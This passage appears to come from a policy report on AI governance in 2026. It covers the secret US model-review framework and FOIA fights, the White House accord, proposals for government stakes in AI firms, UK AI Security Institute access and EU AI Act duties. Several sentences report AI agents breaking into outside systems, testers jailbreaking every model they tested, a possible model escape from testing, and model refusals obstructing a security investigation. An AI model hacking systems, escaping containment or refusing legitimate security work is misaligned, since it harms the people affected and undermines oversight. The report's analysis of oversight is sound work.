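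Their seventh question is central to the licensing debate. They ask for the legal basis of any changes to a model that officials requested, "formally or informally", while raising the prospect of a penalty. They also ask how officials recorded such requests. If officials made a request only by telephone, Congress or a court might have nothing to examine later.

The senators supported government action on dangerous models but worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese ones. They gave the example of Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because the American models' refusals got in the way. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also raised questions in a 5 August letter to Treasury Secretary Bessent about federal oversight of unreleased models (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased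 AI Models*, 2026).

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but not the standards, requirements and structure of the process.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-September the government produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the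 documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in those categories, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records. One of the records is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

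The government cited three exemptions for those seven pages. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged government communications, such as drafts and legal advice. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising, because the White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps a few passages are classified, such as any that refer to the threshold. The use of Exemption 5 is also surprising, because courts generally don't let an agency treat a final policy as a draft, and officials had already discussed this one with the companies. The government also maintains that it can't separate any part for release. A judge may accept that, but it is a strong claim to make about the rules of a voluntary programme.

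### Which secrets have a security reason

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. If the government published them, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the results would mean little. Attackers might also learn something from the questions. A published threshold would be easier to evade, because a developer could aim for a score just below it. Software flaws that a model finds during testing have to stay secret until someone repairs them, and developers are entitled to protection for their trade secrets. There is also some reason to hide the list of trusted partners, since a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose which company to break into.

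None of this applies to most of what the senators asked, because an enemy gains very little from learning which official makes a decision, what law authorises it, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. The government could publish those rules while keeping the tests secret.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even reveal that one took place. Outsiders can't check whether officials treat two developers with similar models alike, which was the main question about the June order against Anthropic. They also can't tell whether a requested change to a model had anything to do with security. CAISI's reports used to provide some of this information, at least about what the models could do.

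Secrecy also makes it harder to know how much the government relies on the developers' own judgement. OpenAI's experts helped CAISI understand GPT-5.6, which was sensible because they knew the model best. The Pentagon similarly relied on AT&T's expertise in 1981, but in that case a judge held a hearing and found out how much of the Pentagon's study had come from the company.

### Astra and the White House accord

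OpenAI's next major model, Astra, went through the new process much more quietly. According to CBS News, Altman said the company had submitted it for government review and called the process "productive". That may mean the framework worked as intended, with officials testing the model privately and causing no last-minute problems. The public learned less from his remark than it had about GPT-5.6, when journalists found out which offices had intervened and roughly how many customers the government had approved. Altman's remark didn't cover what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

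On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports the halt as the company's own decision. The next day Trump met the leaders of the main AI companies at the White House. Several of these leaders had called for slower development after AI agents broke into outside systems. Trump promised not to limit the technology and instead signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new term for AI. The other signatories were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

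The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four "layers of controls and audits":

- They monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that it does not hack into systems in unintended ways.
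- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and the accord leaves open turning the four steps into law. It goes further than Executive Order 14409 in covering biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and in applying from training onwards. The earlier start matters because the July incidents showed that a model can do damage before its developer releases it. An outside auditor could catch problems that a company's own staff had missed or preferred not to report.

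But none of the four layers involves the government, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. If an auditor finds that a company has ignored a dangerous fault, the report goes to that company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he planned to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over "the whole enterprise". Amodei, who had just signed, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

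## Proposals for US government shares in AI companies

While officials worked out how to test new AI models, President Trump was considering whether the government should own part of the companies that make them. The government has not announced a deal with any frontier AI developer, but since 2025 it has bought stakes in dozens of other companies. When Trump discussed the idea, he pointed to the largest of these purchases, in the chipmaker Intel.

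### The Intel stake

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the Commerce Department 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, $5.7 billion of this came from grants under the CHIPS Act, which Congress funded in 2022 to bring chip-making to the United States. The other $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. The government had already promised Intel this money, but now required shares in return.

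Intel (2025) described the government's ownership as passive, with no board seat and no right to inside information. The government must vote with Intel's board, except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. If an AI developer accepted the same terms and its shareholders voted on whether to refuse military work, the government could probably vote as it liked.

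GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Semiconductors* (2026) that, in exchange for the shares, the Commerce Department had removed every project milestone Intel had not yet met. The department now counts all six of Intel's projects as complete because the company has spent enough money on them. ITIF, a technology think tank, had warned in *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) that this kind of deal would undermine the grants' purpose of making American factories affordable. In the department's defence, Intel was in serious trouble and might have missed the milestones anyway.

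The purchase has done very well as an investment. The shares were worth $44.6 billion in mid-July 2026. They peaked at $61 billion and had fallen to about $41 billion by late October, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Malay Mail (2026) reports that in May Trump said he "should have asked for more" and wondered whether he was getting any credit.

By the end of September, the government had made 39 deals for shares in companies, worth $27.7 billion, according to a Council on Foreign Relations count that The National cites. A month later the total was 43 deals worth about $30 billion. The deals involve chip, mineral and quantum computing companies and a missile maker. The Government Accountability Office found that the Commerce Department now considers how much equity a company offers when it decides the size of a grant. This gives companies that want public money a reason to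 offer shares.

### Whether the purchases are legal

The CHIPS Act neither allows nor forbids the Commerce Department to take shares. In 2022 the Senate declined to adopt an amendment that would have required the department to do so. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* argues that the department can rely on its broad power to make contracts on terms it considers appropriate, and that the Intel deal probably complied with the letter of the law while violating its spirit. A former Pentagon head of industrial policy is more doubtful, noting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that Congress has explicitly authorized only a handful of agencies to hold equity.

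Courts have had little chance to rule on this, because a company that agrees to a deal is unlikely to challenge it. Intel's agreement is weak evidence that it wanted the deal, since Trump had called for its chief executive to resign only weeks earlier. In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued over what he called an "extortionary" seizure. The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

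### The proposals for AI developers

*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing a government stake with Sam Altman for more than a year before the idea became public in June 2026. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which could pay some of its returns to American households. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested 5 per cent, and that the government might take the same share of other leading developers. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) describes these talks as at an early stage. Officials had limited the release of GPT-5.6 days before the Financial Times report, but this cannot have prompted the idea of a government stake, because those discussions had begun more than a year earlier.

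On 5 June Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become the companies' partner. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), some industry leaders hope that sharing the wealth would make AI less unpopular. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when TIME later asked Trump about investing in the two companies, he replied "I might".

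Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a one-time tax that would give the public half the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, according to a summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. This looks unrealistic for a company like Google, since AT&T had almost two years to give up its local telephone companies.

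A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that it thought would hurt the public. Each year the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The sum is right if the fund is worth $7 trillion, but young AI companies may pay no dividends. If the fund had to sell shares to make the whole payment, it would sell 5 per cent of its holding each year, and the public's 50 per cent stake would shrink to about 30 per cent in ten years. Roll Call (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

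Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July, according to a Reuters source cited by CoinGape. In October it proposed putting 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, if its shareholders approve. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline. The fund would belong to Anthropic, so the government would not hold shares or have a say.

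#### Whether Congress would have to act

Sanders's plan is a tax, so only Congress could impose it. OpenAI's plan may also need a law. Officials paid for the Intel shares with grants that Congress had already funded, but OpenAI has no comparable grant to convert. A donation would avoid that problem, and a willing donor would not sue.

Setting up a body to run a public fund might also require an act of Congress. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 prohibits an agency from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically allows it. The administration has read this law strictly. In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled its award to Natcast, a nonprofit set up under President Biden to run a chip research centre, saying that Natcast's creation had broken the act. A fund that officials created on their own might break it too. Even if Trump could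 accept the shares without Congress, Congress would have to appropriate any money that the Treasury paid out to households.

### What a safety decision would cost the owner

OpenAI (2026) announced a valuation of $852 billion in March. In November, Bloomberg reported that new investors had valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI had not confirmed that figure when The Rio Times published *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026). The table below assumes that a regulator suspends an OpenAI model and the company loses a tenth of its value. The last row divides the fund's loss among roughly 340 million Americans.

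| | 5% at $852 billion | 5% at $1.25 trillion | 50% at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the public's shares | $42.6 billion | $62.5 billion | $426 billion |
| Loss if the company's value falls by a tenth | $4.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Loss per person | $13 | $18 | $125 |

In the invented example of a ministry with a second supplier, suspending a faulty model prevented harm worth 6 and cost the state 3. If the state also owns shares, suspension pays only when

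H > V(1 − q) + s + eD

where e is the state's share of the company and D the fall in the company's value. With a 5 per cent stake, a fall of 60 would use up the whole gain of 3, and the company would again have reason to doubt the regulator's threat.

Governments already have a financial interest in every profitable company, because they tax it. The US takes 21 per cent of corporate profits. A 5 per cent stake would add only about 4 percentage points to that, because it is a claim on what remains after tax.

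The government already benefits from AI companies' growth through taxes, which is a good reason not to exaggerate the conflict of interest from a 5 per cent stake, though not from a 50 per cent one. But a listed company's share price is public, while nobody publishes a daily value for the government's future tax receipts from OpenAI. A president who wants credit when the stake gains value will not want to explain a fall caused by his own regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a financial incentive to help AI companies grow, which suits Trump's existing policy.

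### Return, voice and favouritism

Supporters think the public deserves a share of AI companies' profits. Sanders argues that the companies built their models on the writing, music and other work of millions of people. Lawfare adds the more conventional argument that taxpayers who share a company's risks should also share its gains. This argument fits Intel better than an AI developer with plenty of private investors.

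A small stake would bring a modest return. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, OpenAI's shares would bring each American about $6 a year at the March valuation. Congress could raise the same money through an ordinary tax without owning shares. However, a tax would not capture a rise in the share price as quickly, and the Intel purchase shows how large such a rise can be.

A small stake on Intel's terms would give the public little say. Klein and colleagues recommended ownership as a remedy for hold-up because an owner can decide how to use the asset. A passive shareholder with 5 per cent can't make that decision, so the Pentagon would have had the same argument with Anthropic about usage restrictions even if the government had held such a stake. Sanders's plan would give the public real control, as he intends. Newsday quotes him as saying that the public needs "a significant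 seat at the table".

The danger of favouritism depends on which companies take part. If the fund held 5 per cent of every leading developer, it would have less reason to protect any one of them, since a suspended company's customers would mostly go to another company that the fund partly owned. It would still lose from a strict rule for the whole industry, or from a newcomer that took business from all of them. If only OpenAI gave shares, its competitors would have much more reason to worry, because Pentagon officials choosing between ChatGPT and Claude would know that choosing ChatGPT helped the public fund.

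A government stake might also give OpenAI some protection, because an official who wants to punish a company may hesitate if the government owns part of it. That hesitation could prevent an unfair exclusion as well as a deserved penalty, so it is not entirely bad, but a company should not have to give the government shares to be treated fairly.

There is no proof that the government has favoured Intel over its competitors since the purchase. One test may come from the patent office. In March, in a case about a display maker partly owned by the Chinese government, the office's director said that partial government ownership can bar a company from challenging patents there. Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* (2026) notes that Intel's opponents may now use this against it. If they do, the office will have to decide whether the rule applies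 when the owner is the US government.

### Non-voting shares and independent funds

Non-voting shares would stop officials from using the stake to influence a company, but the government would still profit from a higher share price. Officials can also apply pressure without votes. Intel warned investors that the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws affecting it could limit the company's choices, even though the government had agreed to vote with the board.

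An independent fund would partly separate the shares from the regulators. In Sanders's version, the president would nominate the commissioners from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, but they would also have to promote both public safety and the fund's financial solvency, so they would face the same conflict as a regulator. A fund that only collected and paid out money would be easier to keep separate from regulation, but the public would lose its say in the companies.

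The terms of any government stake should be public. Outsiders can study the Intel agreement because listed companies must disclose such deals to their investors. GAO withheld the details of several other equity deals as proprietary, and OpenAI, which has postponed its stock market listing, might not have to publish an agreement. The former Pentagon official at the Council on Foreign Relations sees government stakes as a potentially useful tool, but wants Congress to define when they are justified and to outlaw conflicts of interest.

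Anthropic's fund would avoid the conflict between the government's roles as owner and regulator. However, the company has not decided who will choose the beneficiaries or how open the fund will be, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

### Full nationalisation

The most extreme option is for the government to take over a developer entirely. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes several steps that would come before this. The government would first require developers to report on their models, then make some releases conditional on its permission, and then bring selected models into classified programmes with priority for its own needs. A takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or in a crisis. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn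 mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, which the article interprets as early contingency planning.

The case for nationalisation starts from the developers' warnings. If a model is too dangerous for the public to use, it is fair to ask why a private company should own it and choose who gets access. A government that relies on the model for targeting or cyber operations will also want to be sure nobody can withhold it. A takeover would give the government control over access, which a 5 per cent stake would not.

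Nationalising AI companies would require an act of Congress and a great deal of money. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had acted unlawfully when he seized the country's steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.8 trillion at their valuations from the first half of 2026. The Cairo Review also raises unresolved questions about liability, intellectual property and competition law, and predicts that Washington will prefer a model like the defence industry's, with private owners and close government supervision.

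Nationalisation would also complete the conflict between owner and regulator, because both would answer to the same president. A state-owned developer could hardly have refused the Pentagon's terms or sued over its exclusion, and without Anthropic's lawsuit the public would know much less about that dispute. Nationalisation might also drive engineers away. China's government has far more power over its companies than the US government has over its own, but according to the Cairo Review it has good reason not to take over its leading AI developers, because they might lose their best researchers and fall behind.

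## The United Kingdom as partner, customer and regulator

The US government can discuss owning frontier AI developers because they are American companies. The British government buys from the same companies and tests some of their models before release, but it has few legal powers over them and depends on their consent. In 2024 ministers promised a law on the most powerful models, but they have not introduced a bill.

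### The three memoranda

In 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government has since abolished, signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three developers. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do but do not oblige them to do it. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* came in February, followed by *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December.

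| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore AI tools that help people find government information and services | Look for uses across government, perhaps including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Investment and science | Explore support for start-ups and universities, a secure AI supply chain, and sharing data on how the economy uses AI | Look for ways to provide infrastructure, perhaps in AI Growth Zones, the areas set aside for data centres | Give British scientists priority access to its scientific models, and support automated laboratories |
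| Security research | Continue joint research with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body | Perhaps start a new programme for sharing technical information | Give the institute "priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

None of the three is legally binding. OpenAI's is the most tentative, because most of its specific ideas follow the word "may". Google DeepMind makes the firmest promise on testing, but doesn't specify which models "priority technical access" covers or how long before release the institute would get them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the signatory is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

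The government promises the companies even less. None of the three memoranda commits it to future purchases, and Google DeepMind's adds that signing will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for public contracts. This addresses the conflict between the government's roles as partner and customer, but none of the memoranda addresses the conflict between its roles as partner and regulator or mentions the promised law.

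### What the government buys

The government was already using OpenAI's GPT-4o when it signed the July memorandum. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* describes Consult, a tool that uses the model to sort the public's responses to consultations, a job that takes officials weeks. Anthropic has since won work helping to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will first help people find jobs and training.

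Neither use makes the developer a strategic supplier, because officials could go back to sorting responses by hand and the government can end a pilot. The government has a greater need for frontier AI in cybersecurity. Two government pilots have used it to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in official systems, and attackers can use similar models to look for them.

The government can buy AI from many companies, but the number of suppliers is a poor measure of its dependence on frontier developers, because a small supplier may have built its product on one of the same few frontier models. Mian (2026), in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that the main purchasing system for AI gives access to 598 suppliers, about 85 per cent of them small or medium-sized.

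In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This could support useful specialists, but it is much less than the $11 billion that OpenAI reportedly raised in November alone.

### How the AI Security Institute gets its access

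The institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, developers agreed to submit new models to it for testing. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to get some of these models before release. According to UK Parliament, the House of Commons science committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that refused to submit its models.

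Ministers have not taken up that idea. A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. The AI minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing. This discretion may encourage companies to cooperate, but it also means that refusing does little harm to their public reputations.

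The companies have good reasons to cooperate anyway. The institute can find faults they have missed, and it has money and staff. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing. Models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50 per cent in 2025. The institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

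The institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 is the best example of early access helping the public. The institute found the model substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had assessed before. Ministers passed this on to companies within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. They added that the institute now estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. The new rate implies eightfold growth in a year rather than almost threefold, so a company planning its defences on the old estimate would have been badly unprepared.

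The institute had early access to Fable 5 but no say over its release. Anthropic released the model in June even though the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic may have been right to do so, since the institute had not completed a working jailbreak.

### When access fell short

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. It gave the model to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, which seems to conflict with what MPs found in 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* more cautiously calls it a first for Anthropic.

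The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to the model. He also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. When the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the matter in Parliament, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke generally about AI's risks and benefits. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

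Later that month it emerged that the White House's office of the national cyber director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* recounts that Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a US official says the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, American agencies must have finished with Astra early enough for the institute to test it too.

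It makes some sense to secure your own systems before giving anyone else a powerful hacking tool. But the delay stopped British testers from finding faults that the Americans had missed, and left Britain less time to prepare its own defences.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister had lobbied for the change, according to a Telegraph report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan did not list all the models being tested. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan was confident about the latest models but said that a country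 relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any agreement will hold.

If a developer declines or delays, the British government can ask again, complain or appeal to Washington. The institute can't fine the company or stop it from selling the model in Britain.

### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, was more tentative. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* quotes it as saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The same article says a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024 and a consultation was expected in late 2025, but neither had appeared by the following spring. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s legislative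 strategy for AI right* does describe the government as drafting a bill on the public safety risks of frontier AI.

Ministers have said more about why the existing approach works than about why the bill is late. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, so that a hospital regulator, for example, would deal with AI in hospitals (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). This is sensible for most AI, but the manifesto had promised a law for the few models whose dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use for them. A Labour supporter of the bill attributed the delay to "competing priorities" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

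Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In August Narayan told Reuters that Britain could legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. By October this had become "We will legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, criticised the plans for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

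The most concrete measure is a set of planned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the changes cover how serious AI incidents and near misses are reported and reviewed. Polo warned that the reporting duty might apply only to victims, such as a power company, and not to the developer whose model caused the incident. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to the same bill on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute.

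Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a separate bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* says the bill defines this as a system that could seriously damage national security by making the authorities ineffective. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one lacks government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

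### Did dependence weaken regulation?

The government says it wants Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI companies, and argues that regulating AI by its use leaves room for innovation. When announcing the Google DeepMind memorandum, DSIT (2025) said that a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in a single month. The pursuit of investment has therefore influenced how strictly Britain regulates AI, but as a declared policy that voters can judge. It would be more troubling if developers had used that ambition, or the government's need for their models, to get the bill delayed.

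The memoranda are poor evidence of this. The draft bill was already late when Anthropic signed the first of them in February 2025. Ministers may have been hoping for investment before then, but the new government also had its first budget and many other bills to deal with in those months. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* speculates that regulators who come to depend on a company's tools will favour the company. That is a reasonable worry for the future, but a tool for sorting consultation responses gives OpenAI very little bargaining power.

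Pressure from Washington is a more plausible cause. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects a "Washington effect", in which American hostility to regulation discourages other governments from legislating. The September dispute partly supports this, because the government was asking the White House for access to models and had a reason not to annoy it with a new law. But Davé's suspicion is based on timing, and Narayan promised to legislate in the same speech that announced the renewed access.

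Matt Clifford's case shows how close the government and the developers can be. Clifford had advised a prime minister on AI and chaired ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In early September 2026 Anthropic hired him for a global lobbying role. The government reportedly agreed at first that he could remain ARIA's chair if he stayed out of its dealings with Anthropic, but he resigned as chair within days. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the chair of the Business and Trade Committee asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict.

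Before Labour took office, a House of Lords committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) had warned about this kind of problem and recommended more transparency at DSIT and the institute to guard against regulatory capture. But Clifford took the job two years after the King's Speech, and neither committee suggested in its letter that he had held up the bill. Showing that a developer had held it up would require a draft that officials weakened after a company objected, or a minister's note linking the delay to an investment.

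### Cooperation or statute

The government argues that access and expertise achieve more than an early law would. Kyle said in 2025 that the institute's work is "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the companies (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In August 2026 Narayan said that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers, and Britain gained that access without a statute. A law passed in 2024 might also have been out of date by now, and a legal right to inspect a model is of little use to officials who don't know how to test it.

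The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute but concludes that voluntary cooperation is not enough. Such cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

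The committee wants the bill in the next session of Parliament. The bill would create a regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training and prohibit a model's release. The institute would supply the technical evidence. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would preserve much of what the government values, because engineers may speak more frankly to scientists who cannot ban their product.

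A law might not have got Mythos 5.1 to British testers. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could have forbidden companies to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but if the White House had told developers to wait before giving the institute access, they would probably have launched without Britain. British companies would then have lost a tool for finding flaws in their software, while attackers elsewhere might have had it. Developers would also have had reason to doubt that Britain would enforce the ban for long, as in the invented example of the ministry with one supplier.

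Statutory powers would help more when the developer is the obstacle. The government could use them to make a company report a model's escape from its testing environment, or delay a release after the institute found a serious fault. Most developers would probably accept a modest delay rather than lose British customers.

Legislation could also make the institute answer to Parliament more reliably. In July 2026, the business committee asked to meet the institute as part of gathering evidence for an inquiry, and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that a public institution should not treat Parliament this way.

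The institute's advice has since made waiting harder to justify. In a letter dated 29 November, it told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

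## The European Union and suppliers based abroad

The European Union has a binding law on frontier AI, while Britain has only promised one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer that breaks this law and order its model off the European market. But Europe has very few frontier developers, so the Commission mostly regulates companies that also answer to another government. In June 2026, an order from that government cut European users off from two of Anthropic's models overnight.

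### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act came into force in 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

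Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models could cause large-scale harm. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, then assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, chemical or biological incidents and loss of human control. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that these providers must also monitor the model once it is on the market, report incidents and have outside experts test it.

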